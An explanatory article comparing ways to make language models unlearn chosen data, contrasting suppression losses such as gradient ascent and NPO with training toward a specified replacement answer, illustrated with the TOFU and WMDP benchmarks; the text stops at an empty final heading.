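# Target-guided unlearning in language models: specifying a replacement answer and limiting what else the update changes

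## What unlearning asks of a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without changing the rest of its behaviour. The reasons for applying it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly privacy, copyright and safety. A model trained on web text may reproduce a person's private details, passages of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Right-to-be-forgotten rules aim to let people have their data erased from digital records, but a language model has no such record to delete, because what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

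### How a model comes to give an answer

The running example comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test built around invented authors, including one named Hsiao Yun-Hwa. A model learns to answer the question "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" with "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer."

A language model does not look this sentence up. It works through tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the steps:

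p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Most of the steps here are easy because the question nearly determines the words "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a". The next step depends on what the model has learned about this author. Suppose the model gives "civil" a probability of 0.9 there. If training cuts that probability to 0.001, the whole sentence becomes 900 times less likely, even though no other step has changed.

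Training uses a loss, written ℓ(y | x), which is the negative logarithm of each answer token's probability, averaged over the answer, so a likely answer has a low loss. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, shifting the weights a little at a time to lower the loss on those examples. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, on their invented authors for five passes through the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Most of the unlearning methods discussed below fine-tune the model again, with a loss designed to remove the answer "civil engineer".

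### Why developers do not simply retrain

The cleanest remedy is to delete the unwanted data and retrain the model from scratch. This produces a retrained reference model, which has never seen the data. But *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls this route "often prohibitively expensive", and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, point out that the rising cost of training rules it out as a response to deletion requests. Maini and colleagues therefore ask that the work of unlearning grow only in proportion to the amount of data to be forgotten, so that one person's request takes very little work.

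Cost is not the only problem with retraining. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) observes that the training text is so large that finding every passage about one person is hard, and that retraining is wasted if the developer misses some of them. Developers can make retraining cheaper by splitting the data into portions, saving copies of the model during training, and restarting from a copy that was not trained on the portion containing the unwanted text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method does not help with a model whose training has already finished.

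Researchers still use the retrained model as an ideal to compare against, though it can behave in surprising ways. Yuan and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned without data about the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa what Hsiao's parents did for a living, and it replied that the father was a renowned makeup artist. A model that never learned a fact may well make up an answer, which is one reason researchers dispute whether the retrained model is the right standard.

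### The sets and the answers

An unlearning task divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains questions the model should no longer be able to answer, along with their answers, while the retain set contains those on which its behaviour should stay the same. Some retain-set questions, called neighbour questions, resemble forget-set questions in form or subject, such as a question about the profession of another invented author's father. Outside benchmarks, nobody has the complete retain set, so researchers approximate it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines neighbouring material with general text such as Wikipedia articles.

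Each forget-set question has an original answer, written y−, which the model gave before unlearning. Here y− is the civil engineer sentence. A method may also assign the question a replacement response, written y+, chosen in advance. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, y+ could be a polite refusal to discuss an individual's family, with an offer to talk about literature instead. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of refusal, preceded by a short passage explaining why the request is off limits. A separate language model writes these responses before unlearning starts. Maini and colleagues used simpler responses, drawn from a hundred ways of saying "I don't know".

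### Two difficulties

A loss that only penalises the original answer lowers that answer's probability but does not determine what replaces it. The probabilities at each step must add up to one, so whatever training removes from "civil" moves to other tokens. It could go to "mechanical", which would make a false statement about the father, to the first word of a refusal, or to a line break.

In practice the probability often shifts to useless output. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, put biology questions to models that had undergone two common forms of suppression, and got long runs of meaningless repeated characters. One of Maini and colleagues' models began a sentence about another invented author's career and then repeated the word "running" over and over. Such output withholds the suppressed information, but users can't tell from it whether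 the system has refused or broken.

The other difficulty is that the weights that produce "civil engineer" as the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father also help to produce other people's professions and ordinary English sentences. Wang and colleagues describe factual, linguistic and reasoning abilities as entangled across a model's parameters. Neighbour questions are the most exposed. TOFU specifies the parents' professions for every author, so the model has been trained on many sentences of nearly the same shape, and a change that lowers the probability of "civil engineer" in one of them can easily disturb the rest.

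Maini and colleagues found that unlearning reduced accuracy more on questions closer to the forgotten material. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of a set of invented authors, using a loss that also rewarded correct answers on the retain set. Accuracy still dropped sharply on the remaining invented authors. It fell less on real authors and hardly changed on general facts about the world.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A model might learn a well-worded refusal for Hsiao Yun-Hwa but then give it when asked about any author's father, a failure called over-refusal. Or the update might preserve the model's answers about every other author but make it produce gibberish on the question it was meant to change.

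### The objective in three terms

Ju and colleagues write the whole task as one quantity for training to minimise, and their formula makes a convenient frame for comparing methods:

ℓ(y+ | x) − λ₁ ℓ(y− | x) + λ₂ ℓ(y′ | x′)

Here x is a forget-set question, x′ is a retain-set question with its usual answer y′, and each term is an average over its set. The first term shrinks as the polite refusal becomes more likely, so minimizing it trains the model to give that replacement answer. The second term has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on "civil engineer" and lowers its probability. The third term is the retention loss, which trains the model to keep answering retain-set questions as before. λ₁ and λ₂ weight suppression and retention relative to learning the refusal. Ju and colleagues used 1.0 and 0.5 on TOFU, and 5.0 and 3.0 on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

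Suppression-only unlearning omits the first term. Some target-guided methods keep the first and drop the second, on the assumption that a well-learned refusal will displace the old answer by itself. Many papers use a different loss for one term or another, but the purposes of the three terms remain recognisable. None of the terms restricts which weights may change, or in what direction. The retention loss penalises damage only on the retain-set examples it includes, so damage that does not affect the model's performance on those examples does not increase this loss. Ju and colleagues therefore add a separate constraint on the update itself.

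### Two meanings of "targeted"

Papers on this subject use "targeted unlearning" in two ways, and it is easy to read one while thinking of the other.

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "target" to mean the subject to be removed, so the word defines how much the model should forget. In the paper's example, the target is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Given a document about him, the model should forget what it knows about Wattenbach but retain the fact that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein, which the document also mentions.

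Yuan and colleagues call an unlearning method targeted if someone specifies what the model should output on the forget set, and untargeted if the model only has to avoid leaking the old content. *BalDRO* (2026) follows this usage, with explicit substitute outputs for each forget-set query. Wang and colleagues also follow it, but narrow it to predefined refusals.

A few papers combine the two. Liao and colleagues require an unlearning target to specify both the scope of the forgetting and the response that follows it. In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) remove only the sensitive facts from an answer, then train the model toward a rewritten answer that keeps the harmless remainder. From here on, target-guided unlearning means training toward a specified output, whatever the scope of the forgetting.

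Specifying a replacement answer brings target-guided unlearning close to model editing, in which an engineer replaces one stored fact with another. Qiu and colleagues distinguish editing from unlearning by its predefined end state, which unlearning need not have. Target-guided unlearning does have one, but it still differs from editing because it requires the original answer to become unrecoverable.

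### TOFU and WMDP

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the pairs from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Two further sets test whether this damages the model's other knowledge. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 100 questions on real authors and 117 on world facts.

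Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone therefore produces a stand-in for the retrained reference model with little compute. The setup is somewhat less realistic, though. A real deletion request would concern facts a model absorbed in its original training, and Liu and colleagues caution that these may differ from facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning.

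WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of that older kind. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions avoid the most dangerous information and cover closely related facts, such as those about a precursor or a component. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and the goal is to bring a model down to about that score without harming its other abilities. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model Ju and colleagues used, started at 64% on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity ones. A multiple-choice score shows whether the model can still pick out the right option, but not what it would write in answer to an open-ended question.

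### What the scores measure

ROUGE measures word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. ROUGE-L recall, the version common in this field, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order and divides its length by the length of the reference. The sentence "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a makeup artist" matches seven of the nine words in the original answer and scores 0.78, even though the occupation, the only part that matters, is wrong. Ju and colleagues also compute ROUGE against the replacement response to measure how closely a model follows its assigned refusal.

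Extraction strength measures how much of the original answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first k of T tokens, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) sets the score at 1 − k/T. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) expresses the same idea as the length of the longest correctly predicted ending divided by the length of the answer. A score of 1 means that the model produces the entire answer from the question alone. If each word counts as one token, a model that needs "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a" before it supplies "civil engineer" scores 2/9, or 0.22. A model can therefore have a fairly low score and still recall all of the sensitive part.

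Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forget set. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, and call the result the truth ratio. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two models' truth ratios come from the same distribution. Higher values are better because they mean the test found less evidence of a difference between the models, and the customary threshold is 0.05. On the 5% split, Ju and colleagues report values from 0.0878 down to about 10⁻¹¹⁹ for different methods.

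Model utility summarises how well the model retains what it was not meant to forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, obtained by measuring probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on each of the retain set, the real authors and the world facts. A single very low score sharply lowers the harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

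The usual check on general ability for WMDP is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Ju and colleagues also report separate results for the subjects closest to the hazardous material, such as college biology and genetics, where an update that changes too much is most likely to do harm.

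## The case for suppressing the answer and naming no replacement

A developer who wants the model to stop giving "civil engineer" as the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father can drop the first term of the objective and train on the other two, so nobody has to decide what the model should say instead. One argument for this is about what unlearning should achieve and another is about what it requires, and a developer can accept either without the other.

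### Why leave the replacement blank

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Such a model would have no information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa and no special rule about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family. A polite refusal is therefore a new behaviour, which the developer must teach and then keep from spreading. Suppression tries to remove what the model learned from the forget set without adding a replacement. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, moves the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Ordinary training lowered that loss, so raising it again should roughly undo that part of the training.

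*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal unlearned model as one that gives each possible answer the same probability as the retrained model does. Training toward a refusal reaches this ideal only if the retrained model would also refuse.

The same reasoning counts against crude suppression. Suppose the retrained model would still guess "civil engineer" with probability 0.05, because engineering is a common job for fathers in the data. An unlearned model that gives it 0.001 then differs from the ideal by at least 0.049 on that answer. The gap grows when retained documents support the suppressed answer. But if the developer suppresses only the exact sentence, the model may still reply that the father "builds bridges for a living". Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma.

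An older argument concerns cost. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) compared unlearning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making models helpful and safe, which needs expensive examples of good answers. Unlearning needs only bad ones, which developers can gather from user reports or by deliberately provoking the model. Yao and colleagues argued that developers with little money should stop harmful output first, because one harmful reply can destroy the trust built by hundreds of good ones. Without an example of a good answer, training cannot steer the model towards one, but it can always move the model away from the bad one. They also expected this to damage large models less than small classifiers.

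Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to cut the share of harmful replies from Llama 2 7B from 54% to 2% on the prompts used for unlearning, and from 51.5% to 1% on harmful prompts it had not seen. On a model that had learned the first Harry Potter novel, the method cut the leak rate from 81% to zero. They reported that it took 2% of the computing time reinforcement learning needs. Much of the output was blank space or a single repeated character, which they accepted as the best one can expect from bad examples alone.

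They also reported that after about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent with no protection for other behaviour, a small model answered an ordinary question about European languages by printing the heading "Answer" over and over. Their full method therefore added a retention loss and a term that trains the model to give random, unrelated replies to harmful prompts, which are already a crude kind of replacement response.

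Yao and colleagues said that they were not trying to match a retrained model. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing gradient ascent and related methods as "output likelihood suppression" rather than machine unlearning. A method can succeed at stopping an output even if it remains unknown whether the data still influences the model.

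### What gradient ascent does to the next word

At each step of an answer, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Raising one token's score therefore lowers every other token's probability.

Let p be the probability of the original answer's next token, here "civil", and let p_k be the probability of some other token k. Gradient ascent lowers log p. The derivative, which *GAW-PO* (2026) sets out in work on a related kind of training, is 1 − p with respect to the score of "civil" and −p_k with respect to the score of token k. One step of size η therefore makes these changes:

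z_civil falls by η(1 − p)

z_k rises by η p_k, for every other token k

The other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the total rise equals the fall. The likeliest alternative gets the largest share. Suppose the model gives "civil" 0.70, "mechanical" 0.20, "software" 0.09 and everything else, treated as one token, 0.01. A single large step with η = 5 has this effect:

| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
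|---|---|---|---|
| civil | 0.70 | −1.50 | 0.18 |
| mechanical | 0.20 | +1.00 | 0.64 |
| software | 0.09 | +0.45 | 0.17 |
| other | 0.01 | +0.05 | 0.01 |

The model now gives a false profession with almost as much confidence as it gave the true one. A second step of the same size takes the probability of "mechanical" to 0.98 and that of "civil" to 0.0002. "Software" drops to 0.02 even though both steps raised its score.

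*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and credits Ren and Sutherland with its usual name, the squeezing effect. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the proportional rule for reinforcement learning, where penalising a wrong answer has the same side effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect gets worse as the penalised answer becomes less likely, as happens during unlearning.

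Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, warn that the lost probability may move to a synonym, so the model drops the word but keeps the fact. In the appendix, they assume that the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. The probability of "mechanical" would then rise from 0.20 to 0.20/(1 − 0.70), or 0.67. The exact step is harsher because it also changes those proportions, raising the ratio of "mechanical" to "software" from 2.2 to 3.9.

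The example assumes that training can set each score separately, but training changes shared weights, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) cautions about its own derivation. A real update may therefore move the probability to an answer quite different from "mechanical".

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The push on the score of "civil" is proportional to 1 − p, so it starts at 0.30 and approaches 1 as the word disappears. *CE-U* (2025) criticises this because the push is weakest when the model is sure of the answer and strongest when there is almost nothing left to remove. Training minimises log p, which has no lower bound. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that this is why such models produce gibberish, even when a retention loss encourages legible text.

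Zhang and colleagues observed the collapse on TOFU. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the benchmark's authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. A developer could stop at the peak, but its position varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

### Gradient difference and negative preference optimisation

Gradient difference adds the retention loss to gradient ascent, which gives the three-term objective without its first term. In Cong and colleagues' comparison, where Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, model utility fell from 0.56 to zero with gradient ascent alone, but only to 0.43 with gradient difference. However, the retention loss cannot go below zero, while the forget term can fall without limit, so a long enough run can still lower the total loss by increasing suppression at the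 expense of everything else.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer. Let r be the current probability of the whole original answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

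(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero the loss approaches zero too, so it has a floor. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and r = e^−20, r^β is e^−2, or about 0.135, and the weight is about 0.24. The answer is by then half a billion times less likely, but for a ten-token answer that is a factor of only about seven per token. At r = e^−50 the weight is down to 0.01.

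For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Of the methods they tried on TOFU, only NPO with a retention loss forgot 10% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. With a much heavier retention loss, it could forget 90%. A moderate retention loss also improved forgetting, which surprised them. They guess that it preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model produces familiar sentences with the wrong names.

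The worked example also predicts this. NPO shrinks the step but doesn't change its direction, so "mechanical" still gains the most for any given step. The most likely result of suppression is therefore a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues can accept this because a model that never saw the data would also make things up, but it conflicts with Yao and colleagues' argument that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

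Two other losses limit the forgetting update more strongly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* switches off its forget term once the answer's score is low enough relative to those of a few competing tokens. *CE-U* sets the answer token's probability to zero in the model's own prediction, rescales the other probabilities, and trains the model toward the result. The update shrinks as the token's probability approaches zero, but in the example the target would still give "mechanical" a probability of 0.67.

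In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stabilize gradient ascent differently. They mix in ordinary answers to similar questions, or "I don't know" when they find no close match. With the best of several mixing rates, this raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on the small OPT-2.7B model but brought no gain on Llama-2-7B.

NPO has a further weakness when deletion requests arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues ran ten successive requests on TOFU, each for 1% of the authors, and NPO's utility fell to nearly zero within a few requests. Each request starts from the model the previous one produced, so r resets to 1 and the update returns to full strength. Measuring r against the original model every time kept utility steady, but the developer must then store a model that still contains everything people have asked to remove.

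### What the failures look like

Liao and colleagues got meaningless repeated characters from two models that had been suppressed on WMDP's biology material, one with NPO and the other with gradient difference. They had each model produce its most likely token at every step. When asked how one bacterial injection system differs from others, the NPO model printed what looks like an endless run of line breaks. The gradient-difference model answered a question about a virus protein with a repeating string of slashes and asterisks. It gave the same string when asked when the State of Israel was established, which is unrelated to the forget set.

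Liao and colleagues then put the bacterial question to the NPO model in Spanish. The model replied in English with a passage about a 35-year-old woman whose tumours surgeons could not remove because of something called a "PVI". The reply does not answer the question or mention bacteria or injection systems, so it does not support their claim that the model "still reveals the same knowledge" when the question is translated. The example does show that the suppression acted differently in the two languages, since the original question produced gibberish and the translation produced fluent but irrelevant text. That difference is a reason to suspect that the knowledge survives in Spanish, but confirming it would require a correct Spanish answer or a better-than-chance score on the translated multiple-choice questions.

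Liao and colleagues' scores suggest that unlearning caused widespread damage to the models' answers to unrelated questions. They had another language model grade answers from 0 to 10. On MMLU questions, the original model scored 5.53 for readability, the NPO model 1.71 and the gradient-difference model zero. The two unlearned models' near-zero marks for unlearning quality are weaker evidence, because that scale measures rejection and helpfulness, and a method that doesn't teach refusal can hardly score well on either. However, on questions from a books benchmark, the gradient-difference model's answers were slightly more readable than the original's.

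### Maximising entropy

Yuan and colleagues also name no replacement answer, but they specify how the probability should be distributed. Their loss measures how far each next-token prediction is from a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Lowering this loss raises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. In the four-token example, each token would end with a probability of 0.25, so no false profession would become more likely than the others. The loss is zero once the distribution is uniform, so minimizing it requires no further change. Yuan and colleagues based the uniform target on a model with random weights, which has learned no facts about anyone.

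They tested it on facts a model had learned in its original training, a harder case than TOFU. The forget set contained Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers to questions about 20 real people it knew well. The retention loss used another 20 people, and the test of neighbouring knowledge used 20 more. All the methods in the figures below used the same kind of retention loss. Forget efficacy is higher when answers on the forget set are less like the originals.

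| Model | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA (general facts) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

This is the best evidence that the severe damage from gradient ascent comes from its particular loss and is not an unavoidable result of leaving the replacement unspecified. Maximum entropy forgot more than NPO and did far less harm, though utility on neighbouring people still fell by about a fifth. However, the forget-efficacy score averages several kinds of similarity to the original answer and omits the one measure in the set that detects repetitive text, so a model that printed nonsense would score well. Maximum entropy could benefit from this flaw because it trains the model toward a uniform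 distribution, which produces random tokens. The method also still has a target, although the target is a distribution and not specific words. Cong and colleagues point out that this distribution matches a retrained model only if the retrained model would be equally uncertain about everything.

### Acting only on the words that carry the secret

In "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", only the last two words are private. Gradient ascent and NPO push down the whole sentence, including words the model needs to describe every other author's father. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after NPO, a model asked for a novel by Evelyn Desmet, an invented author it was meant to remember, answered "The Last Refuge" instead of the correct title, "Crimson Horizon".

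Their framework, Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), first sorts the words of each answer into general and unwanted. One way is to hide each word in turn and have a small language model predict it. Words it predicts correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted. GPT-4 can also sort the words directly. But when Zhou and colleagues simply restricted NPO to the unwanted words, the model's utility still fell by 74%. Its loss on the general words also rose, even though training had not targeted them, because the update changed weights that both kinds of words share.

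In response, they added a term that trains the model to keep predicting the general words. They also lowered the unwanted token's raw score instead of its probability, because training can also lower a probability by raising the scores of all the other tokens. In the running example, lowering the raw score removes the extra boost for "mechanical", and the remaining tokens keep their proportions. However, "mechanical" still becomes the most likely token, and its probability approaches 0.67 as "civil" disappears. Since the sentence pattern is preserved, the model is then quite likely to give a fluent false answer.

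Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU) also addresses that problem. Zhai and colleagues act only on the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, reasoning that a model steered away from "civil" will not reach "engineer" the way it did before. At those positions, they pull the scores of the original model's 5,000 highest-scoring tokens toward a common value c by minimising the average of (z − c)², where z is a token's score. The scores for "civil", "mechanical" and "software" therefore fall together. A separate term keeps the model's predictions for the ordinary words close to what they were.

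With Llama-2-7B forgetting 5% of TOFU, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.624, almost the same as the 0.628 before unlearning. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.63 and a utility of 0.59. When Zhai and colleagues acted on only the top token, utility fell to about 0.0001. They attribute this to probability moving to synonyms, but that would better explain a leak of the forgotten answers than a loss of utility. PALU also made the forgotten answers harder to recognise as training data than they are for a retrained model, which Zhai and colleagues count as a success. If unlearning should restore a model that had never seen the answers, this is an overshoot, because such a model would assign them a higher probability.

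Comparisons with NPO in these papers need care. Zhai and colleagues report a utility of 0.59 for NPO, while Cong and colleagues report 0.17 at similar forget quality, using the same benchmark split and models of the same family and size. Differences in tuning or in the retention loss may explain much of this gap. Zhou and colleagues report that utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 with NPO and that their own method preserved most of it, but the two methods are nearly level on Llama-2-7B in Zhai and colleagues' table.

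### Subtracting what the data contributed

Cong and colleagues take the goal of matching a retrained model most literally. Their method, EASE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects its scores each time it produces a token. It trains two small assistant models, one on the forget set plus the retain-set questions most similar to it, and the other on those retain-set questions alone. EASE subtracts a multiple of the first assistant's scores from the model's own and adds back a multiple of the second's. The net correction should remove only the forget set's contribution. EASE doesn't specify a replacement, such as a refusal or a uniform distribution, and an answer that other data support can survive.

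The test used 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten and one retained author. The original model's replies had a word overlap of 0.37 with the forgotten answers, and a retrained model's had 0.28. NPO reduced this overlap to 0.31, but its overlap with the retained answers fell from 0.26 to 0.17. EASE reached 0.25 on the forgotten answers without lowering its overlap with the retained ones. EASE depends heavily on finding the most similar retain-set questions. In a separate test, replacing them with random ones cut model utility from 0.63 to 0.15.

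EASE also leaves the original model intact, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the correction and recover the answer "civil engineer". Yuan and colleagues object to such methods on privacy grounds.

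## The case for specifying the replacement

An unlearned model must still output something when a user asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Suppression lowers the probability of the original answer without specifying another, so the softmax tends to shift probability to the next most likely profession and, if training continues, to a string of line breaks. The argument for specifying a replacement is that the people who deploy a model are responsible for its replies and should therefore decide what those replies are.

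Security is another reason to specify the replacement. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that incoherent or evasive output can show an attacker that unlearning has taken place, and so where to look for the removed data. This is a good argument against gibberish, but it also counts against most refusals, because refusing to discuss Hsiao Yun-Hwa reveals that there is something to find. Only a claim not to know or an ordinary wrong answer would hide the removal.

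Training toward a chosen response is also more stable than training away from one. In a single step, ordinary likelihood training raises the target token's score by η(1 − p), where p is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score by η times that token's own probability. This reverses gradient ascent, so the strongest competitor loses the most and the probability goes to a word the developer picked. Suppose the model starts its reply with "The" with probability 0.97 and with "I" with probability 0.01, and the replacement is "I don't know." One step with η = 5 raises "I" to 0.98 and cuts "The" to 0.005. The next update is tiny because 1 − p has fallen to 0.02. The loss cannot go below zero, so the forget term has a natural stopping point.

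The same calculation shows a weakness, because it does not involve the word "civil". The model learns to begin with "I", so it never reaches the profession. But if a user supplies the words "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", nothing in the training directly discourages the model from continuing with "civil".

### Generic wording and fixed templates

An influential early method left most of the choice to a formula. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books, which strengthened its preference for words peculiar to them. They then computed a generic score for each possible next token:

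z_generic = z_original − α max(0, z_reinforced − z_original)

The formula lowers the score of any token that becomes more likely with extra exposure to the books, so the top remaining token is roughly what somebody unfamiliar with the books might write. GPT-4 also supplied ordinary substitutes for names and invented terms. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these generic tokens with the usual likelihood loss. On the running question, this approach might replace "civil engineer" with a common profession such as "teacher". Nobody picks that word in advance, so the method specifies the kind of replacement but not the exact reply.

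Fixed templates specify the reply exactly. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of their hundred ways of saying "I don't know" and minimised

ℓ(y_idk | x) + ℓ(y′ | x′)

where y_idk is the template and the other term is the usual retention loss. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the model might learn to reply "I'm not informed on that subject." Papers often call this method preference optimisation, or PO, which is confusing because the loss never compares two answers.

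Templates take almost no effort to write, but the same hundred sentences are used for every question. They contain nothing about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so the model has to learn from the questions alone which ones to answer with "I don't know". The output can also still degenerate. When Liao and colleagues asked a template-trained model who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it answered with five different templates in a row.

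Including the person's name in the refusal template gives the model more information. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Refuse*, using refusals such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Hsiao Yun-Hwa." They also made extra training questions by swapping names. For example, they replaced Robert Burns's name in a question about his nationality with a protected person's name and paired the new question with a refusal. When they swapped in an unprotected person's name, they paired the question with the original model's answer.

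Their test used 466 real people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct already answered at least 80% of questions correctly, and the model had to forget a tenth of them. On a score that combines forgetting with retention, the name-aware method beat the best alternative, a plain "I don't know" template with a retention loss, by 5.65 points. The plain template was better at blocking answers about the people to be forgotten, but it did more damage to answers about everyone else.

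### Setting the replacement against the old answer

DPO, the method from which NPO derives, trains on both answers at once. Let r₊ be the replacement's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and r₋ the same ratio for the original answer. For each question the loss is

log(1 + (r₋ / r₊)^β)

If r₊ stays at 1, this is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor, so DPO amounts to NPO with a destination. Each step pushes the template up and the civil engineer sentence down, and both pushes carry the same weight:

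(r₋ / r₊)^β / (1 + (r₋ / r₊)^β)

The weight starts at 0.5 and depends only on how the likelihoods of the two answers have changed relative to each other, so learning the template is enough to shrink it. If training makes "I don't know" e^20 times likelier, then with β = 0.1 that alone cuts the weight to 0.12, and the downward push on "civil engineer" weakens with it. This may partly explain why pairing the answers doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues also tried the paired loss on their real people, and it did not beat plain likelihood training on the same kind of template.

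Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), which Mekala, Dorna and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps this loss but uses a plausible alternative answer as the replacement, such as "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a pharmacist." The motive, according to Ju and colleagues, is that negative feedback alone can produce inconsistent or low-quality responses. An ordinary, fluent answer avoids both problems without teaching the model to refuse.

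The choice of replacement also changes where in the reply training acts. The pharmacist and civil engineer sentences are identical up to the profession. The probabilities of those shared words appear in both r₊ and r₋ and cancel, so training acts only at the step where the model chooses between "pharmacist" and "civil". With a refusal, much of the training acts on the first word of the reply. An alternative answer should therefore act on the fact more directly than a refusal does, provided its wording stays close to the original.

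The drawback is that the developer deliberately trains the model to make false statements. This is harmless for an invented author, and it resembles the retrained model's output that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a makeup artist. But a real person who asks a company to erase their data may object if the model then gives them a made-up career. And if the replacement is always the same, the model has simply learned a new claim, which is model editing.

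Xu, Zhao and colleagues' *ReLearn* (2025) tries to avoid both the falsehood and the refusal. A language model rewrites each forget-set question in several ways and writes benign answers that stay on the subject but leave out the sensitive detail. For the running question, such an answer might be "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father had a professional career that shaped the family's outlook." Training then minimises ordinary losses on the new answers and on the retain set:

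ℓ(y+ | x̃) + retention loss

where x̃ stands for the rewritten versions of the question. There is no suppression term, so the method relies on the new answer displacing the old one. Because the model only ever trains on fluent text, nothing pushes it towards gibberish. The vagueness is a limitation, though. It suits a biography, where there is usually something harmless to add, better than a question about making a pathogen more infectious, where a vague but relevant answer may still help.

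### Targeted reasoning unlearning

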